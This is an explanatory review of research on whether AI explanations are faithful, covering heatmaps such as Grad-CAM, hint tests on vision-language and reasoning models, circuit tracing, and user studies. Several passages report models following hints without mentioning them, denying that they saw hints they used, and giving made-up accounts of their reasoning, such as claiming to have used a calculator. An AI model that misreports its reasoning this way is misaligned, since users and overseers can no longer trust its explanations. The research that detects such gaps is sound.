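Many studies compare heatmaps with outlines that people drew around the relevant object. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) is the largest such comparison for chest X-rays, and it covers seven heatmap methods applied to networks that detect ten conditions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew a second set, which shows how closely experts agree.

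The researchers used two measures. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is a perfect match. The hit rate is the share of images in which the heatmap's hottest point lies inside the reference outline. The two measures can differ widely, and in one example a heatmap scored a hit with an overlap of only 0.078.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap was about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower. Its overlap was 76.2 per cent worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1 per cent better for consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, as one would expect from a map that starts as a coarse grid.

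These comparisons used only images in which the network had correctly detected the condition, so detection errors don't explain the gap. The network may have relied on something outside the outline, in which case a faithful heatmap should miss the target, or it may have used the right region and the heatmap misplaced it. Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, illustrate the difficulty of telling which happened. The network detected them very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, yet the overlap was only 0.163. Perhaps it recognised patients likely to have a device by other signs, or Grad-CAM's grid was too coarse for a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. An outline records where the abnormality is, but neither the outline nor the heatmap shows which pixels the network's score depended on.

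A good match is just as ambiguous. People tend to photograph a mole in the middle of the frame, so a heatmap that was always red in the centre would overlap well with a dermatologist's outline.

### Better outlines without better faithfulness

Developers can train a network so that its heatmaps align more closely with the target. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether this also makes the maps more faithful. Their networks distinguished three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They trained one version with the added goal that the Grad-CAM map should flip or crop with the image. The training did not use the tumour outlines.

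| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added goal | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | Added goal |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Added goal |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Added goal |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

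The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three faithfulness tests gave conflicting results. The differences on insertion and deletion were also no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so the safest reading is that faithfulness did not clearly change. The first three rows alone would give a misleading impression of great success.

Akter and colleagues had reason to doubt the tumour outlines as a standard for judging heatmaps. Earlier research had shown that the type of tumour in this collection can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, partly because of how people selected the slices. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94 per cent of the time, yet the hottest point lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent of images. The heatmaps could be correctly showing that the networks used the wrong evidence.

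Jia and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between overlap and deletion score on photographs of manufactured goods. ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped best with the actual defects, at 0.244, so anyone choosing by eye would probably have picked them. But they had the worst deletion score of the four networks' own maps, at 0.770. Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best deletion score and an overlap of only 0.133.

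### Whether more accurate classifiers have more faithful heatmaps

Göller and colleagues tested whether heatmaps improve as a classifier becomes more accurate, which would be convenient because accuracy is much easier to measure. They trained three convolutional networks on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes each and saved ten states of every network during training, with accuracies from about 10 to 80 per cent. They measured faithfulness by checking how closely Grad-CAM's importance values matched the change in the output when they removed the corresponding parts of the image.

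Göller and colleagues found no consistent trend for Grad-CAM in any of the three networks. CRAFT, a method in the same study that explains outputs through learned concepts, did improve with accuracy in the two more modern networks, but on other tests. In VGG16, and to a lesser degree in ResNet50, the Grad-CAM maps became more concentrated as accuracy rose, which a viewer might well take for a clearer explanation. They also became less stable, meaning that slight changes to the picture altered the heatmap more.

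However, stability is no more reliable as a guide. In the wafer study, DenseNet121's Grad-CAM maps were the most stable on a typical image, with a median similarity of about 0.99 after small rotations, shifts and added noise. They were stable because the blob stayed in much the same place whatever the wafer looked like.

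## Tests of textual rationales against the model's behaviour

A heatmap ranks the parts of an image, so researchers can test it by covering the highest-ranked part and checking whether the output changes. A textual rationale such as "the border is irregular" gives no such ranking, so researchers usually change the input in a way whose effect they can measure, then check whether the rationale reflects the change.

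Most of these tests use models that write both the answer and the reasons. There is less to learn from testing a separate language model that receives only the photograph and the label, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

### The hint test

The most common test adds a hint that points to a wrong answer:

1. The researchers ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B" or a tick beside option B in the image. The evidence for the right answer stays the same.
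3. They pick out the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. In those cases, they check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

Suppose researchers show an assistant 100 photographs of harmless moles and ask whether each is a melanoma or a nevus. (The numbers here are invented.) The assistant correctly answers "nevus" for 80 of them. The researchers then print the word "melanoma" with a small tick in the corner of each of those 80 photographs, and 30 answers change to "melanoma". The assistant mentions the tick in six of its rationales for the 30 changed answers, and in the other 24 it gives reasons such as an irregular border.

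| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the hint | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Rationales that mention the hint, among those answers | 6 / 30 | 20% |
| Answers that followed the hint silently | 24 / 80 | 30% |

Some answers might have changed anyway, since many models generate text partly at random. If asking again without the tick changed 4 of the 80 answers, the tick would account for only about 26 of the 30 switches.

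The rationales that don't mention the tick leave out something that probably changed the answer. This omission is stronger evidence against a rationale than a mention is in its favour, because a rationale can mention the tick and still be wrong about everything else.

### Hints and biases in the image

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) put the hint inside the picture, adding marks that endorsed a wrong option to scenes of coloured polygons. In one scene, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple, but answered red once the marks were added. Across 50 scenes that the model had got right without hints, the marks changed 44 answers to the wrong option, and the rationales for 40 of those answers did not mention the marks.

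The researchers then added a written hint that pointed to the same wrong option. With the hint, 49 of the 50 answers were wrong, but only six of those errors were silent. Anyone who counted only silent errors would have seen a great improvement, even though the model made more mistakes.

Most of these 49 rationales were also only half complete. Thirty-five mentioned only the written hint, three only the marks, five both and six neither. The marks alone had changed 44 answers, yet 41 rationales left them out. The test cannot show whether the model failed to detect the marks or detected them without reporting them.

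Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried three commercial models, with hints in both the text and the image:

| Model | Task | Followed the hints | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
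| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recoloured photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

The groups are small and the set-ups differed, so the table can't be used to rank the models. It does show that the same model can ignore hints on one task and follow them on another without mentioning them.

One possible remedy is to instruct the model to cite its evidence and disclose any hints. On 40 polygon scenes, this reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors from six to none, but 39 answers were still wrong. On 65 recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83.1 to 95.4 per cent with the same instruction.

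Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared matching hints in text and images. They asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera, and hinted at an answer in the question, in writing on the image, or with a thicker box around one object. Only models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length mentioned the hints at a substantial rate. Even these models mentioned image hints less often than text hints, and hardly ever mentioned the thicker box.

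The same study tested spurious cues in two existing image collections. One task was to tell water birds from land birds, with the background as the spurious cue. Depending on the model, between 41 and 94 per cent of the rationales cited the background as a reason. The other task was to decide whether a celebrity's hair was blond. Blond hair is more common among the women in that collection, and 11 of the 12 models tested did worse on blond men and non-blond women, usually by a few percentage points. Yet the share of rationales that cited gender was zero for 11 models and 1 per cent for the other. This comparison is less conclusive than a hint test because the two groups contain different photographs, and blond men may be harder to classify for other reasons.

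Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that rationales tend to include cues that sound like reasonable grounds for the answer, such as water for a water bird, rather than cues that don't, such as gender for blond hair. If they are right, a rationale would tend to leave out a cue like a ruler beside a mole.

Some rationales contradicted themselves. One described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A lay user could notice this without knowing about any hint. Such contradictions were less common when the bias was in the image.

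### Editing the feature that the rationale cites

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) tests the reasons a rationale gives, whereas a hint test checks for what it leaves out. A vision-language model answered a question about a picture and explained its answer. A language model then listed the visual features cited in the explanation, and an image editor changed one of them. After software had checked that the rest of the picture was mostly unchanged, the researchers asked the vision-language model the question again.

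One explanation cited the strings of a racket. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, like that of a paddle, but the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

The model can keep its answer if the edit leaves it correct. A car without headlights is still a car, for example, but the new explanation must stop citing the headlights. Another language model judged whether the answer and the explanation both fitted the edited picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of six models on 300 pairs of pictures and questions, with 0.60, where 1 would mean that every response fitted. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. Two people who checked 100 of the edits agreed with each other on 88, and the automatic judgement matched theirs on 83 of those 88. When GPT-5.2 both listed the features and judged the responses, Gemini's score fell to 0.54.

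The model may have cited the strings because rackets usually have them, or it may have misread the edited picture. Either way, a user would be wrong to read the explanation as a description of the image. A pass is less informative than a failure because, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, it shows only that the tested edits revealed no inconsistency.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy fell only marginally even when researchers covered up to 75 per cent of the visual evidence. A rationale may therefore describe visual evidence that the model did not need.

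### Hint tests on language models without images

Hint tests began with text-only language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased prompts towards particular answers, for instance by always putting the correct option first in the worked examples. The models chose the favoured answers more often, but their written reasoning did not mention the bias.

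In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hints to test two models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete.

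Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the type of hint, and was 79.4 per cent for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission but only 35.5 per cent for a false claim that the model had given the same answer before.

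DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his standard for an acknowledgement was broader. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent, so readers can't treat these rates as a fixed property of a model.

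The results also depend on which text people can read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the long working text and the final reply separately for words related to a hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed the hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the working text in 55.4 per cent, only in the reply in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of the working texts but in none of the 819 replies. These shares are rough, because searching for words such as "source" or "pattern" will catch some irrelevant uses and miss paraphrases. But the difference is large, and someone who sees only the final reply would miss most of the mentions.

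### Comparing the stated method with the computation

In hint tests, researchers use a model's inputs and outputs to infer what influenced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, instead traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 (*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the paths produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

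To trace the computation, the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This network represents the model's activity with a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". For a given prompt, software calculates how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer, and draws these links as a graph. The researchers then suppressed or strengthened features in the original model to check whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

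Even for short prompts, the graphs captured only part of the computation. They did not explain how the model's attention operation selected which information to pass on. The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition example is therefore good evidence that a model can describe a method it did not use, but it does not show how often this happens.

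The researchers also compared the graphs with reasoning the model wrote before answering. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news article about the research, reports that the two matched for a simple problem. For a harder one, the researchers gave the model a proposed solution to check. The model wrote steps that justified an incorrect solution, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the proposal. When it was given no proposal, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

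### Contradictions and predictions

A model's rationales can contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, give the example of a model that explains one answer by saying that an image contains a dog and another by saying that the same image contains no dog. To find such contradictions, their software formed statements that contradicted an explanation and searched for inputs that would make the model produce those statements. They tested this on a text-only model that judges how two sentences are logically related, and found a significant number of contradictions.

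A contradiction between two explanations shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the model's decisions rather than its explanations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu's thesis, points out that both explanations may be faithful, since the model may really have treated the dog as present for one answer and absent for the other.

A user might ask the model to check its own reasoning for errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a separate session, flagged a step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed an illogical shortcut. But it also raised 40 false alarms across the 69 answers tested, so a user would have learned little from a warning.

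Simulatability tests ask whether a rationale helps a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. If an assistant answers "melanoma" because "the border is irregular", the reader might expect "nevus" for a version of the photograph with a smooth border. Suppose readers predict 12 of 20 such answers correctly without the rationale. If they predict 18 with it, the rationale has told them something about the model. If they still predict 12, it has not helped. (These numbers are also invented.)

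Balasubramanian and colleagues object that such tests assume a logically consistent model. If the model relied on the border in one photograph and ignored it in the next, a reader would predict wrongly even though the first rationale was accurate. A rationale can also pass the test while omitting a hint, because it may contain enough detail to predict the answer without mentioning everything that influenced that answer (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*).

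### When a rationale is incomplete but informative

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful rationales with incomplete ones. A few sentences can't cover everything that happens in a large network, so a rationale may omit the hint but accurately report other factors. A rationale that denies seeing a hint is harder to defend. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using a hint.

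Zaman and Srivastava tested their argument on three small language models, using rationales that had failed a hint test. They replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, and in one setting 60 per cent did. When an answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

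They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through such reasoning. In the formulas below, p is the probability of the hinted answer:

- direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written under the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

If the probability were 0.10 for the original pair, 0.30 with the hinted question and 0.45 with the hinted reasoning, the direct effect would be 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35. In the experiment with a professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for every model and task. The reasoning therefore affected the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards. It can still omit what first led to the answer, as in the earlier example of the violet ink and the irregular border.

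A model can also omit a hint in one attempt and mention it in another. The chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned the professor's suggestion was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below half for the other two small models. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or marked with black squares. The result supports the argument about incompleteness for some hints, but a person with a phone normally reads only one rationale.

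Tests that replace a model's written reasoning are hard to interpret because the text often names the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading hints and gave it different texts to continue from. The model got three right when it continued from its own misled reasoning, 30 when it continued from reasoning it had written before seeing the hints, and 38 when it continued from only its earlier answer, without reasons. When the researchers removed the answer from the earlier reasoning, the model got only one right. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the stated answer rather than the reasons, although the edited texts were also somewhat generic.

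Researchers can also test when reasoning matters by cutting it short. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, asked 18 models for an answer after successive parts of their reasoning. Many models favoured their final answer within the first few steps. On mathematics problems with diagrams, models trained to reason at length became steadily more accurate as the researchers kept more of the reasoning, while the others improved little. On a set of school science questions, most models gained little from the later steps.

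Reasoning that helps the model can still mislead a reader. In another experiment, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put the whole problem in the image and a misleading hint in the text. They used a separate language model to judge from the written reasoning whether the image or the text had determined the answer. This was harder to tell for models trained to reason at length, because their longer, more fluent texts often seemed to rely on the image when the answer had come from the hint.

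## Experiments on whether heatmaps help people predict a model or catch its errors

A heatmap may do well on every test of how well it reflects the model and still not help the person looking at it. To measure whether heatmaps help, researchers give people tasks with known answers, such as predicting a classifier's next label or spotting a wrong one, and compare those who see heatmaps with those who see something else. Most of these experiments used convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015, so the exact percentages are out of date, but what people can learn from a heatmap has probably changed less.

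### The original Grad-CAM studies

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the first, they chose photographs containing exactly two kinds of labelled object and visualised a network's evidence for one of them. They then asked 43 workers which object the visualisation showed. The workers were right for 61.23 per cent of the Guided Grad-CAM pictures and 44.44 per cent of the guided backpropagation pictures. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but workers still misread almost four in ten of its pictures.

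In the second study, 54 workers compared the reliability of two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using one visual explanation from each. Both networks had labelled every photograph correctly, so the workers could judge them only by the explanations. The rating scale ran from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and 2 that it was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

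Guided backpropagation alone therefore accounted for most of the preference for VGG-16. Its drawings hardly change when random numbers replace all of a network's learned weights, so the workers may have been responding to how clean the drawings looked, which can differ between two networks for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

Neither study tested whether people could predict a label or find a mistake, and the second excluded mistakes. People can recognise that a picture points to the cat and not the dog without knowing why the network's output was "cat". The woman with the phone already knows that the app is assessing her mole, so she would learn little from a picture that only points to it.

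Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, used a similar naming task for vision-language models, which can produce a heatmap for any word. The heatmap for "sheep" may highlight a dog, because the model's internal representations of the two words overlap. The researchers showed 200 people from 21 countries 31 heatmaps each, made with Grad-CAM and four other methods. Participants could choose either of two objects in the photograph or "none of them". They identified the class more accurately and with more confidence when the researchers had first removed the overlap with related words. The extra option makes this a better test than the original, because people could recognise that a heatmap was for something absent from the picture, but it still tests only whether people can tell what the heatmap points to.

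### Predicting the model's next answer

People who understand how a classifier works should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with 64 people in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. All the participants had a technical background, so they were not lay users, and the heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of Grad-CAM.

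The participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they could study 12 similar examples. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants saw heatmaps for the examples, but nobody saw one for the photograph they had to judge.

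People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for the others. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The network was wrong about eight of the 14, so someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57.1 per cent. Participants expected it to be right 67.3 per cent of the time. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, but only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses.

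Heatmaps have particular trouble with misses, where the network fails to recognize an animal in the image. The map shows evidence for the animal, and in a miss the network has usually found very little, so there is little to see. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a person would notice at once if the animal's ears were hidden, but the heatmap does not mark missing features.

The heatmaps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, parts of the animal, such as its legs or outline, made up 83.9 per cent of their answers with heatmaps and 54.6 per cent without. People without heatmaps more often mentioned the background and colours. This is an improvement only if the network used the animal's parts, which the study did not test. The heatmaps may have drawn attention away from properties they cannot show well, such as contrast.

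Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger version with lay participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), and included Grad-CAM among the methods. They collected data from 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed about 240 people for each of three tasks. Each person studied five photographs with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs without heatmaps. They did this three times, with new photographs each time. While studying, some groups also saw heatmaps, made by a different method for each group. One group saw only the labels, and another saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each photograph, which did not depend on the network.

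The tasks differed in what there was to learn:

- A network distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. Half the examples had wrong labels, so knowing the animals was no help.
- A second network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape.
- A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of these examples also had wrong labels.

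The table gives the percentage of the network's labels that people predicted correctly in each round.

| Task | Shown while studying | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | Labels only | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| | Labels and Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Leaves | Labels only | 70.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| | Labels and Grad-CAM | 81.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| Foxes | Labels only | 58.8 | 62.2 | 58.8 |
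| | Labels and Grad-CAM | 54.4 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM was the most helpful of the six methods for huskies and wolves, and the gain was large. The maps of eye-catching parts did not help on that task, so having something colourful to study does not alone explain the benefit. For leaves, Grad-CAM's advantage was not statistically significant, although three other methods had a significant effect. For foxes, none of the six methods helped.

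Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to heatmaps showing where the features a model uses are, but not what those features are. Snow and fur are in different parts of an image, so a heatmap can show that the network is using the snow. With two kinds of fox, the heatmap may highlight the ears for both, so people do not learn whether the network associates a given class with pointed or broad ears. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike.

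Telling a melanoma from an ordinary mole is more like telling the foxes apart, since a red patch over the mole could accompany either label. A ruler or a patch of ink would be more like the snow, and a heatmap might well reveal that the model relied on it. But the participants who discovered the snow had up to 15 examples to compare, while the woman has one photograph.

### Finding faulty models and wrong labels

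Outside research, people need to notice when a classifier is defective or when a particular label is wrong, rather than predict its labels.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) describes a 2020 study in which Adebayo and colleagues asked people whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. Heatmaps made people less willing to recommend a faulty classifier and more willing to recommend a sound one, but did not lead them to reject the faulty one outright.

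Müller reports that in this line of research, heatmaps helped people judge classifiers that relied on a spurious cue, but not ones that had learned from wrong labels, had lost some of their training or were given unfamiliar kinds of images. In those last three cases, people tended to ignore the heatmaps and rely on the labels the classifier gave, which works only if they can tell when a label is wrong.

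Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to judge individual labels. Half the group worked with everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, the other half with 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. One group had nothing else to go on. Others also saw one of the following:

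- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the parts of the image that best preserve the classifier's confidence
- a map of the most prominent object, made by separate software that knew nothing about the classifier
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label

The researchers drew equally on correctly labelled photographs, wrongly labelled ones, and photographs they had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

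| Shown with the label | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and prominent-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Adding a Grad-CAM heatmap to the confidence score made almost no difference. On everyday images, it helped about as much as a map unconnected to the classifier. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", for example, the heatmap gave little sign of the error because it highlighted the bird, as it might have done for a correct label. The similar images showed real lorikeets, whose blue and orange plumage looked quite different. But with dogs, similar images did harm, probably because lay users could not distinguish the breed in the photograph from a closely related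 one.

Two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, far more than a user would normally encounter. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recalculated the results for unaltered photographs, with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions, and the heatmaps looked more useful. On everyday images, software that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level made the right decision 80.79 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence figure were right 84.79 per cent of the time, and the best group with a heatmap was right 88.77 per cent of the time.

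On dog breeds, the same kind of software was right 81.14 per cent of the time. People did worse whether they were shown confidence figures or heatmaps, so the heatmaps were not the only cause. When users know little about a subject, as most people do about skin, a simple rule based on the confidence figure may be more accurate than their own judgement, with or without a heatmap.

Technical training did not obviously help. The researchers repeated the test on everyday and altered images with 11 machine-learning specialists. The five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent, and the six who saw similar images averaged 76.67 per cent. These groups are too small for a firm comparison.

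*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at people's confidence in wrong predictions. The study tested Grad-CAM and three methods that build the explanation into the classifier, with nearly 1,000 participants, most of whom had little background in machine learning. The pictures included bird species that most people cannot identify, and the researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to use the explanations.

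In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Both are headline figures from a study of four methods, so they don't measure Grad-CAM alone.

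*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE*'s use of ratings, arguing that people differ widely when asked to put fine-grained numbers on vague ideas. This criticism applies more to explanations built from example image parts than to heatmaps, and it does not affect the multiple-choice result. However, an app normally shows one label with one explanation, and people shown predictions this way found most of the wrong ones convincing.

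### A direct comparison of three heatmap methods

Few experiments compare heatmap methods on technical scores, human performance and trust at once. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) did so in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. They chose graduates because the task required some understanding of heatmaps, so the results do not apply directly to lay users. About half of the participants had no previous experience with heatmaps.

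The researchers randomly assigned each person to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Participants read instructions and passed a short comprehension test. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of that class's images a ResNet50 network labelled correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs the network would label correctly.

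| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
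| Best results on seven technical scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than either of the other groups. On single photographs, they did significantly better than only the LIME group. The differences were small, and an average error of 18 percentage points would be enough to mistake a network that is right 60 per cent of the time for one that is right 78 per cent.

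All three groups saw heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show that Grad-CAM is better than no heatmap. Participants may have owed some of their success to the photographs, since people can see when a picture is too blurred or crowded to classify easily.

Trust and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, even though Grad-CAM led to better estimates. An app developer who chose a heatmap based on users' trust ratings would therefore have had no reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

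### Technical scores and usefulness to people

Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven technical scores, including deletion, but it did not lead to the best estimates. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that it would help people most.

In a class-by-class comparison, heatmaps with better technical scores only sometimes went with better estimates. Users of guided backpropagation and LIME made smaller errors for classes with better deletion scores, and users of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation made smaller errors when a larger share of the heatmap fell inside a box around the object. But LIME users made larger errors for classes with better insertion scores, and Grad-CAM users and LIME users both did better when the maps were less stable. With only 12 classes, one or two unusual ones could have produced such patterns, so the details may not hold up in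 another experiment.

The earlier studies found a similar mismatch with other scores. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well a heatmap locates the object. The highest correlation was only 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday images. For Grad-CAM on dog images, and for extremal perturbation on both image sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often answered correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

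Colin and colleagues used the deletion score, which is closer to a test of faithfulness, but it did not predict which methods would help people. In the two tasks where heatmaps were useful, the least useful methods were among those with the best scores. The heatmaps for foxes were also not noticeably less faithful by this measure than those for huskies and wolves.

People may be unable to use the information in faithful heatmaps, either because it is too detailed or because it gives a location when they need a feature. Alternatively, the scores may be poor measures of faithfulness, which is plausible because deletion results depend heavily on what replaces the deleted region. The fox task supports the first explanation, since even a perfect map of the ears would not show which ear shape matters. The second may still account for some of the mismatch in the other tasks. Either way, heatmaps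 that score well still need to be tested with people.

### Why the results conflict

Müller reviewed 68 studies, from 52 publications, of how heatmaps affect people's performance. At least 61.8 per cent of the studies used lay participants, and 57.4 per cent used Grad-CAM. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55.3 per cent found a benefit, 70.2 per cent found no effect and 29.8 per cent found harm. These percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could report a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

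Sorting the studies by task resolves much of the conflict between their results. Some tasks are about the model, such as predicting its labels or finding out whether it relies on a spurious cue, while others are about the image, such as identifying the species in a photograph. Müller found that heatmaps mainly helped with tasks about the model, and most consistently with detecting biases. Even among these tasks, the benefit depends more on what people have to work out than on the instructions they receive. Colin and colleagues asked everyone to predict the network's label, and found that heatmaps helped a lot in the snow case but not in the fox case.

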